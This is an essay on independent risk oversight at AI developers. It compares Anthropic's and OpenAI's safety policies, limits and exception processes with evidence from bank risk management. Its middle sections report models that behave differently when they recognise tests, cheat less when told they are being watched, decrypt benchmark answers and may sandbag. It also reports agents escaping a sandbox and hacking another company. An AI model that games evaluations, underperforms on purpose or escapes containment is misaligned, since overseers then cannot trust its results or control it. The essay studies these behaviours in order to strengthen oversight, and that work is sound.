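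Anthropic then lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, with an earlier assessment if effective compute grew fourfold. It also replaced the sixfold buffer, and a requirement to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, with more general wording. It argued that the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. That is believable, and the company deserves credit for publishing lapses that outsiders would probably never have found. But it had missed its own standard, assessed the harm itself and then relaxed the standard. An independent risk function might have agreed to the six months, but it could also have asked for something in return, such as a rule that no evaluation counts unless it includes the basic techniques.

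### From fixed tests to strong arguments

In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance for the board to approve, explaining that its best tests changed too often for this to be practical. Developers would instead make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. The 2026 versions of the policy set out, for each threshold, a "strong argument" that any frontier developer should be able to make. One such argument is that the developer's AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet much of this standard, but stops short of promising to do so regardless of what its competitors do.

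Who judges a model's safety matters much more when the case rests on an argument than when it rests on a fixed test, because anyone who knows the test score and the limit can see whether there is a breach. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise its methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board receives the report and the internal criticism, but usually after that decision.

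thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by feel, without indicating what higher score would have triggered its second biological threshold. thezvi agreed with that particular decision, and the complaint is still fair. If no result would count as a breach, the risk function cannot detect one.

Fixed tests also have problems. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated and no longer register gains in capability. A limit based on such a test is no longer useful. Arguments can also include evidence that no planned test would have produced. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

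Under this kind of policy, a risk function's most useful power is to prepare the opposing case. Before the research team drafts its argument, the risk function could write down which findings would defeat that argument. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report is a partial precedent, since an internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the draft and Anthropic made edits in response. The company could also keep a few fixed tests as tripwires. Because tests change often, part-time directors should not have to review each test plan, but full-time risk staff could approve a change within a day or so.

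### When models can tell they are being tested

Tests and arguments are both less convincing if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied on the model to disclose it would therefore miss most cases.

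Anthropic has since looked inside its models for signs of evaluation awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company's analysis linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A risk function would need that estimate to adjust a score.

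A small experiment suggests that some models cheat much less when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a test environment that tempted them to cheat, then added one line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that a model recognises as a test could reveal only about a fifth of its cheating.

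A model that recognises a test can score higher or lower than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, which would inflate its score. A model could also "sandbag", or underperform on purpose. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raises the possibility that a model would do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

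Bad results therefore deserve more weight than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

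A risk function that accepts this will want a say in more than the test itself. It could require paired tests, with and without cues that reveal the model is being tested, and use the gap between the results to judge how far to trust them. It could keep some tests hidden from the people who train the model. It would also need records of how the model behaves in real work inside the company, and the means to examine the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to those internal workings. An internal risk function should be able to get this access more easily, unless it has to ask the research team to operate the tools.

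## What happens when a model or a safeguard breaches a safety limit?

A team whose model has breached a safety limit usually has a plausible reason to continue. The test may be faulty, or the fix may be only a week away. Sometimes the reason is good enough, so a company needs a way to permit exceptions without making every limit negotiable.

### Early warnings and hard limits

A developer can set two levels for the same danger. At an early-warning level, staff test the model more closely and start preparing stronger safeguards, but work continues. At a hard limit, work stops unless someone with the authority allows it to continue.

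Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set an early warning and a full threshold for models that can do AI research. The early warning, which Anthropic called a checkpoint, was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. At that point Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold and aim to be close to meeting a stronger security standard. The full threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to meet the stronger security standard and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

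A warning has to come early enough for people to act on it. Suppose successive models gain 4 percentage points a month on a hacking test, and the safeguards take five months to build. The warning level then needs to be at least 20 points below the hard limit. Similarly, under the OCC's standards, large banks should set limits that prompt them to cut risk before their capital is in danger.

A company can also turn a hard limit into an early warning, as Anthropic did in October 2024 with its threshold for models that can replicate and adapt on their own. Before the change, reaching the threshold would have required stronger safeguards. Afterward, it required only further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities at the level it had first set did not call for the stronger safeguards.

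A safety policy also needs a rule for uncertain test results. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as over a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely under it. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 with Astra, a forthcoming model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, so it paused any work on the model that did not meet tighter security rules. Treating an uncertain result as over the limit is safer, because otherwise a team could stay under the limit by leaving its tests unfinished.

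### From breach to permission

In a hypothetical case, a developer lets staff use a model inside company systems only if an automated monitor catches at least 95% of planted sabotage attempts. In a new test, the monitor catches 88 of 100. Staff already rely on the model, and the research team says it can repair the monitor in two weeks.

A test found this breach, but a company also needs to notice breaches between tests. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with better monitoring. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September,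 a model in training reached the internet through a network fault. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Whoever finds a breach should have to tell the head of risk within a set time, such as 24 hours. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its Responsible Scaling Officer to notify the board "promptly" of material cases of noncompliance, and allowed minor ones to wait for a quarterly summary. A fixed deadline is easier to enforce, and staff do not have to decide how serious a breach is before they report it. The OCC expects banks to set rules in advance for ranking breaches by severity and for when and how to report them to the board, the risk unit, internal audit and the OCC itself. It also expects a bank to explain in writing how it has resolved each breach or plans to.

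When a model or a safeguard breaches a safety limit, use of the model should stop until someone grants an exception. If use continued while managers decided, the research team would benefit from any delay. Stopping by default gives the team a reason to repair a faulty monitor quickly. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described such a default when the company tightened its rules in August 2026. Staff could not continue their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

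If the default is to stop, the developer also needs a control that works. OpenAI can cut off further model output to research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI built the control into the systems that run its models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

If the research lead wants to keep using the model, they should request an exception in writing. The request should state the limit, the test result, the reason for continuing, what could go wrong and how long the exception would last. A written reason is harder to change later, and an auditor can compare it with what happened.

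Someone outside the project should approve exceptions. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures when the company could not immediately put the required safeguards in place. A chief executive is outside the research team but usually has a stake in the launch. A stronger arrangement would require the head of risk to agree to every exception, and the board's risk committee to agree to those involving the most dangerous capabilities.

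An approver who agrees should ask for compensating safeguards. Anthropic required its interim measures to give "the same level of assurance" as the standard they replaced. Its examples included switching to a less capable model for dangerous subjects and storing a model's weights on an isolated network. In the invented case, the company could cut the model off from its most sensitive systems and have a person review every code change the model makes. Someone should also test those reviewers with planted sabotage attempts, because the reviewers may do no better than the faulty monitor.

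The permission should expire after two weeks, and use should stop again unless the monitor has passed. Anthropic's interim measures had no fixed end date and could last until the full safeguards were ready. Without an end date, nobody has to explain why a repair planned for two weeks has taken four months. Someone more senior than the original approver should decide on renewals, because a second delay suggests the first estimate was poor.

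The risk function should record every breach and every request for an exception in a register, including the requests it refused. The OCC wants the consequences for breaches at a bank to reflect how large, frequent and repeated they are, and a bank cannot judge that without records. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) has a useful format, although it covers safety goals rather than breaches of limits. This public archive keeps the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, so readers can compare results with what the company promised.

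### Why the board needs the total

Exceptions that look reasonable individually can add up to a risk that nobody would have approved. Suppose a company runs twelve activities and limits each to a 0.1% yearly chance of serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%. If each activity then gets an exception that raises its risk to 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure rises to 1 − 0.995¹², or about 5.8%. The approver reviewed each increase of 0.4 percentage points but never the combined increase from 1.2% to 5.8%.

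Three such exceptions would double the total to about 2.4%. Expiry dates also make a large difference. If all twelve activities had exceptions that lasted only three months, the yearly risk of each activity would be about 0.2% and the total would again be about 2.4%.

However, the activities may not be independent. If all twelve rely on one monitor, and only a fault in that monitor can cause a serious failure, the chance of any serious failure could be as low as 0.5%, but it would affect all twelve activities at once. The board therefore needs to know which exceptions depend on the same safeguard. For example, twelve requests might each list careful human review as a safeguard but rely on the same five reviewers.

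The OCC asks banks, where possible, to set limits for the whole bank that they can divide among business units. AI developers cannot yet do this with much confidence, because they have no reliable way to turn test results into probabilities. Their boards can still see how many exceptions are open, how long each has lasted and which safeguards they share. A board could also cap the number open at once. Once the cap was reached, a team wanting a new exception would first have to help close an old one.

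### Four ways past a limit

After a breach, the company can proceed by granting a formal exception, but it can also reinterpret the limit, measure again or rewrite the limit. The table applies each option to the monitor that caught 88 of 100 sabotage attempts when the limit was at least 95%.

| Way past the limit | In the invented case | What the record shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Formal exception | Staff use the model for two more weeks with extra checks | A breach, an approver and an end date |
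| New reading of the rule | Managers decide that the limit does not cover small trials, and call the current use a trial | Perhaps nothing |
| New measurement | Testers drop eight of the missed attempts as unrealistic, so the score becomes 88 out of 92, or 95.7% | A pass |
| Rewritten rule | The company lowers the limit to 85% | A pass under the new limit |

Any of these can be the right decision. The eight attempts might be unrealistic, and the 95% limit might have been a guess. But only the formal exception keeps the breach on record and requires the company to revisit the decision on a set date.

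The other routes can also need less approval. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive could use their own judgement to resolve an unintended ambiguity, and the company would aim to clarify the wording in the next update. But the board had to approve a rewrite of the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the body of trustees that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

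A company could close these gaps by adding one rule to its exception process. After a breach, any new interpretation, measurement or limit that would turn the breach into a pass would count as a request for an exception. Staff could still correct a bad test, but someone outside the project would have to agree, and the original result would stay in the register.

### How Anthropic rewrote its limits

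Anthropic publishes dated versions of its policy with a list of changes, so outsiders can follow what happened to its limits.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard, which covers the theft of model weights. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. An insider counted as sophisticated if they had access to the systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access, regardless of their skill. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections.

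Anthropic gave its reasons in the list of policy changes reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft, so the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. The threat from automated AI research was mainly that models would sabotage work inside the company, which generally does not involve theft.

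The point about sabotage is reasonable. The argument about weapons is weaker, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online could give many people the model without its safeguards. The timing also matters, because Anthropic's explanation leaves open whether the company could have met the old wording. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it corrected a badly defined limit or changed one because it could not comply. A temporary exception would have made the reason clear.

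The launch of Claude Opus 4 also drew attention to Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic had dropped the promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels and that keeping it would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

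Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the change when the model came out. A spokesperson told the publication that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching those capabilities. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, saying that changes require board approval.

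The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because the policy document states that Anthropic had dropped the promise and explains why. But the summary on Anthropic's website mentioned only the new commitment to reconsider thresholds. The change reduced the time to prepare, because under the new wording Anthropic could wait to specify safeguards until just before it trained or deployed a model that needed them.

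The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause from its policy. It had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For instance, if it could not meet the ASL-3 security standard, it was to pause training of comparable or stronger models. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

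Another reason is that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would trigger a pause or very costly safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, its new policy dropped that threshold, along with the promise to make a written safety case for it, and kept only a higher one.

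The old policy also pressed staff to build safeguards, which softer goals may not do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original goals was to create "forcing functions". If a company has declared it unsafe to train a certain model without certain safeguards, its staff have an urgent reason to build them. Anthropic now hopes to get the same effect by publishing a list of safety goals and grading its own progress on them.

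In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi accuses Anthropic of breaking promises people had relied on, and so making later promises harder to believe. thezvi still credits the company for announcing the change openly, which thezvi thinks is much better than silently altering the policy just before a release. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to see the change more favourably. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that it had long reserved the right to relax its requirements if rivals did not match them. They had also doubted that it would ever really pause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

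Williams and Freund consider three options for Anthropic: pause as promised, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. Anthropic could also have kept the limit and exceeded it under a formal exception, approved by the board and published with an end date. Anthropic would probably still have had rivals on that date, so the board might have renewed the exception repeatedly. But with each renewal, the company would have publicly admitted that it was operating beyond its own limit, and directors would have had to put their names to that admission.

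Anthropic's new policy still commits it to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. This may seldom apply, since chief executive Dario Amodei has said that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. That November it postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay suggests that the company can still slow down after having dropped its earlier commitment to pause. But management chose the delay and can choose its length, whereas a limit is supposed to bind when management would rather go ahead.

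### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm rigorously that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

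The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Anthropic had a similar clause, which it gradually widened. In 2023 it allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's clause is narrower in that a rival must already have released a system.

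Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause. One problem is that a single careless developer could lower the standard for everyone, because companies that need only stay a little more protective than the worst can all move down towards it. The test of overall risk may not prevent this, since each company could honestly find that its own adjustment adds little risk, just as each of the twelve exceptions in the earlier example adds only 0.4 points. But several weakly guarded models are more dangerous than one, because an attacker who fails with one model can try the next.

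The clause includes public notice and a serious test of risk, as a sound exception process would, but it has no end date, so OpenAI would not automatically have to restore its safeguards if the rival improved its own or withdrew the system. The clause may change. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

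### Reporting deviations afterwards

Since February 2026, Anthropic has described its safeguards in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It has committed either to keep its practice in line with these descriptions or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It will also discuss how each noteworthy deviation affected the level of risk, even if the deviation was temporary.

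This has some advantages over requiring staff to request exceptions in advance. The public can read about deviations, whereas a company could keep an exceptions register private. Staff can also respond to an emergency without waiting for approval, and they may be more willing to admit small lapses if nobody treats those lapses as unauthorised.

The public may not learn of a deviation for months, however. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, a report can describe the company's position on a date up to 30 days before publication. If a deviation began the day after that cut-off and the next report came six months after the last, readers would learn of it about seven months after it started. By then the company might have replaced the model.

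Reporting a deviation afterwards also means that, before it begins, nobody outside the project can refuse it and nobody has to propose compensating safeguards or an end date. Anthropic says it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but it explicitly excludes temporary changes and does not define how long "temporary" is. It also decides which deviations are noteworthy, so a series of small ones could go unreported even if they added up to a large one.

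Anthropic still has some checks in advance. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment, and the board and the LTBT must approve a report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. Outside such cases, the company will often judge a deviation after it knows the outcome. A deviation with a 0.5% chance of serious failure will end without one 199 times out of 200, and will then look sensible. Someone who has to approve it beforehand doesn't know the outcome and has to consider the risk itself.

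## What does evidence from banks show about independent risk functions?

Banks have had risk functions for decades, and researchers can measure banks' mistakes by counting bad loans and trading losses. Studies have found different results on how much these functions help. At one European bank, giving risk managers the final say over riskier mortgages cut defaults by more than half. But when a US law required banks to appoint chief risk officers, economists found no effect on risk.

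### Risk managers who can refuse a loan

The European result comes from *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), which covers about 75,000 mortgage applications made between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank rewarded loan officers for lending more, while risk managers earned a fixed salary and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. A computer rated each application from 1 (best) to 12, using figures the loan officer entered. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves, but about 11% of all applications had to go to a risk manager, who made the final decision without speaking to the borrower.

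The applications that went to risk managers were riskier to begin with, so Berg compared loans just either side of the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. From May 2009, for loans worth 90% to 100% of the property's value, a loan officer could approve an application rated 5 but needed a risk manager for one rated 6. Within two years, 4.36% of the loans rated 5 had defaulted, compared with only 2.54% of those rated 6, which were expected to be riskier. After allowing for the way defaults normally rise with the rating, Berg's 2014 draft estimated that involving risk managers cut the default rate by 2.8 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds.

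The bank had moved the cut-off in May 2009, which allowed a second test. Risk managers became involved in some kinds of loan for the first time, and the odds of default on those loans fell by almost 60% compared with loans whose treatment stayed the same. Both methods can show cause and effect if nothing else about the loans changed at the cut-off or on that date. Berg checked with the bank's staff, for example, that they did not also use the cut-off to set prices.

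Loan officers could try to avoid a review by changing the figures until the rating improved. Berg had records of both their first and last entries, and the effect remained when he sorted applications by the first entry. But Berg, Puri and Rocholl found in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. A research team at an AI developer would be similarly tempted to manipulate results if its own test determined whether a model needed an independent review.

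The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. If they halved the default rate, from 5% to 2.5%, purely by rejecting the worst fifth, about 15% of the rejected loans would have defaulted (0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%). The bank's margin on a mortgage was only about 1% a year, so it was probably better off without those loans.

But rejections may not explain the whole effect, because loan officers may also have stopped putting forward weak applications. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, the official who argued against making someone a saint. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and candidates rarely failed, but people prepared their cases properly because they expected a challenge. The effect was about as large for experienced loan officers as for inexperienced ones, which also suggests that the risk managers' incentives mattered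 more than any greater experience they had.

That is encouraging for AI developers, whose risk staff will often know less about a model than the people who built it. But a mortgage is much easier to judge than an AI model. The risk managers had standard documents and usually decided within a day or two.

### Rank, pay and reporting lines

Studies of whole banks cover more of what a risk function does, but they have a harder time showing cause. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of the risk function at 72 US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. It combines six facts about each bank:

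- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The study's measure of risk was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank, this was 4.7%. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical method. An average bank's shares would then fall by about 4.1% to 4.4% on such days, instead of 4.7%.

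The higher estimate comes from following each bank over time, so a lasting difference between cautious and reckless banks cannot explain it. A change in a bank's attitude to risk still could, because after a scare a bank might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time, without the promotion causing the cut. Ellul and Yerramilli think this happens, but their further tests suggest that it does not explain the whole result.

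The index is also a rough measure of independence. It leaves out who could dismiss the risk officer and whether the officer could stop a trade. Ellul and Yerramilli had to use a stand-in figure for the officer's pay in about four-fifths of cases, because the officer was not among the five best-paid executives whose pay banks had to publish.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whether US banks' share returns between July 2007 and December 2008 varied with the chief risk officer's reporting line. Among 85 mostly large banks, shares lost 26% on average. Returns were about 24 percentage points higher than at otherwise similar banks where the chief risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Having the risk officer on the executive board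 made no clear difference.

The gap is large, but only seven of the banks had a risk officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. A couple of unusual banks could have produced much of it. Aebi and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the reporting line from whatever led a bank to choose it. They give no separate result for officers who reported to both, so the study does little to settle whether that arrangement is better than reporting only to the board. It adds to the reasons for not having the risk officer report only to the chief executive.

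Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one, unless the committee met more than about six times a year. Banks with more directors from finance also tended to do worse, though this result was not always statistically significant. They suggest that boards had pushed for profits before the crisis, which meant taking more risk. If so, filling an AI developer's board with AI experts will not necessarily make the board more cautious.

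### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came closer to an experiment. It required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Some banks already had both, while others had to change. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues) compared how risk changed in these two groups, and also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

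Neither comparison showed that the new committees and officers reduced risk. The economists ran 120 versions of the analysis, with different measures of risk and different comparison groups. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), their summary of the work, reports that 83% of the versions showed no significant effect, 14% showed more risk and 3% showed less. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction, though probably fewer than the 14% that showed more risk. But the 120 versions reuse the same banks, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 separate studies would be.

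This design is better at showing cause than a correlation across banks, but it tests only what happened when the law imposed a risk officer on banks that had not chosen to have one. Some of those banks may have complied formally without changing how they operated. Dodd-Frank also required the officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. In an earlier version of the study, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2019) said they could not tell from public documents whether banks did this. Too few banks were near the $50 billion line to use the cut-off method for risk officers.

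Risk officers might even make things worse. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) offers two explanations for why banks bought far more new and untested derivatives after appointing risk officers. The first is that many risk officers wanted the best return for a given level of risk, and derivatives seemed to offer it. The second is "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to act irresponsibly afterwards. Traders may have been less careful because risk was now someone else's job, which is the false sense of security that critics of the three lines model complain about.

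The studies are easier to reconcile if authority over particular decisions matters more than having a risk officer. In Berg's study, risk managers could refuse a loan and the loan officer could not overrule them. The studies of whole banks mostly recorded a title, a salary or a committee rather than this kind of authority. *Risk governance*, by Gontarek and Belghitar, partly fits this reading, because it found better results at US banks whose boards adopted practices for setting how much risk to accept, though this is again only a correlation. A competing explanation is that risk staff are good at judging mortgages but poor at judging a whole bank. If so, a veto over model launches would achieve less than Berg's result suggests, because a frontier model is harder to judge than a mortgage.

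### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up positions so large that one of its traders became known as the "London Whale". A 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. The bank recorded these breaches and reported them to managers, who often responded by disputing the measure or raising the limit.

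One of the limits applied to value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The office exceeded this limit in January 2012. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, developed within the office, that roughly halved the estimate. The breach disappeared although the positions had not shrunk, and the traders then added to them. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank went back to the old model in May.

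JPMorgan had a separate group that reviewed its models. The group approved the new model on condition that the office made certain improvements, but it did not make the office complete them before using the model, and the office did not finish them. A better rule would have kept the old estimate in force until the reviewers could explain why the new one was so much lower.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

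Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, used money from several banks to make huge bets on a small number of shares. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos collapsed in March 2021. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the firm's report, published that July, found no fraud. Both the business unit and the risk staff had known for months that Archegos was over its limits. One limit capped the bank's potential exposure at $20 million, and by the summer of 2020 the exposure was more than ten times that.

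Credit Suisse could have demanded more collateral at short notice from Archegos, a valued client. Instead, its staff tried to persuade Archegos to agree to new terms, and Archegos kept putting them off. A committee of senior business and risk managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no firm deadline. In March 2021, while the bank was still waiting for an answer, it paid Archegos $2.4 billion, mostly gains on its bets.

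Credit Suisse could exceed its limit with few consequences, whereas JPMorgan needed a new model to get past its own. Credit Suisse's risk staff did not use their authority, and did not raise the matter with the bank's leaders until it was too late. An exception with an expiry date would have forced someone to decide. In September 2020, for instance, the committee could have given Archegos 30 days to provide more collateral, after which the bank would have had to start reducing its exposure.

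### Silicon Valley Bank's vacant post

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The bank had invested much of their money in long-term bonds, which fell in value as interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while rates were rising quickly.

The vacancy explains only part of the failure. The bank had been breaching its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by assuming that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. This reduced the risk on paper, and the bank kept the bonds. The Federal Reserve called the assumptions counterintuitive. It also criticised the bank's board and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, who had found many of the weaknesses but had been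 slow to make the bank fix them.

A chief risk officer might have objected to the new assumptions, but only one with power over the method could have blocked them. An AI developer could reduce the danger of a vacancy by naming a deputy who immediately takes over all the post's powers. Without a deputy, any launch that needed the head of risk's approval would have to wait, which would give the chief executive a good reason to fill the post quickly.

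All three banks' own measures had picked up the danger before the loss, so better detection alone would probably not have saved them. However, three failures cannot show how often this happens, because inquiries cover disasters and not the breaches that risk officers quietly corrected.

### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer launches too few models to repeat Berg's study on its own launches. If independent review halved the chance of a launch going badly wrong, from 4% to 2%, a researcher would need about 1,140 launches with a review and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A developer launching one major model every 110 days would take almost 700 years to produce that many.

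Developers do make many smaller decisions that are more like mortgage approvals, such as whether to let an AI agent use a sensitive system. A developer could score these requests by a fixed rule, send those above a cut-off to the risk function, and compare how often incidents follow requests just above and just below the cut-off. Within a year or two, it might know whether the reviews prevent ordinary mistakes. It would learn less about whether they prevent rare catastrophes, which may have different causes.

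Companies do not always learn from their losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the highest tail risk during Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. An AI developer will have fewer bad outcomes to learn from than banks have, so it has more reason to take near misses seriously.

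Supervisors can also inspect and punish banks. In 2023 the Federal Reserve fined UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse, $268.5 million over Archegos. Supervision seems to affect how much risk banks take. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, studied a 2018 law that loosened oversight of some large US banks. Risk and profits both rose at the banks that benefited. The banks' own risk functions evidently did not make up for the lighter oversight. This is a reason to doubt that an internal risk function would be enough at an AI developer, where outside supervision is newer and less developed.

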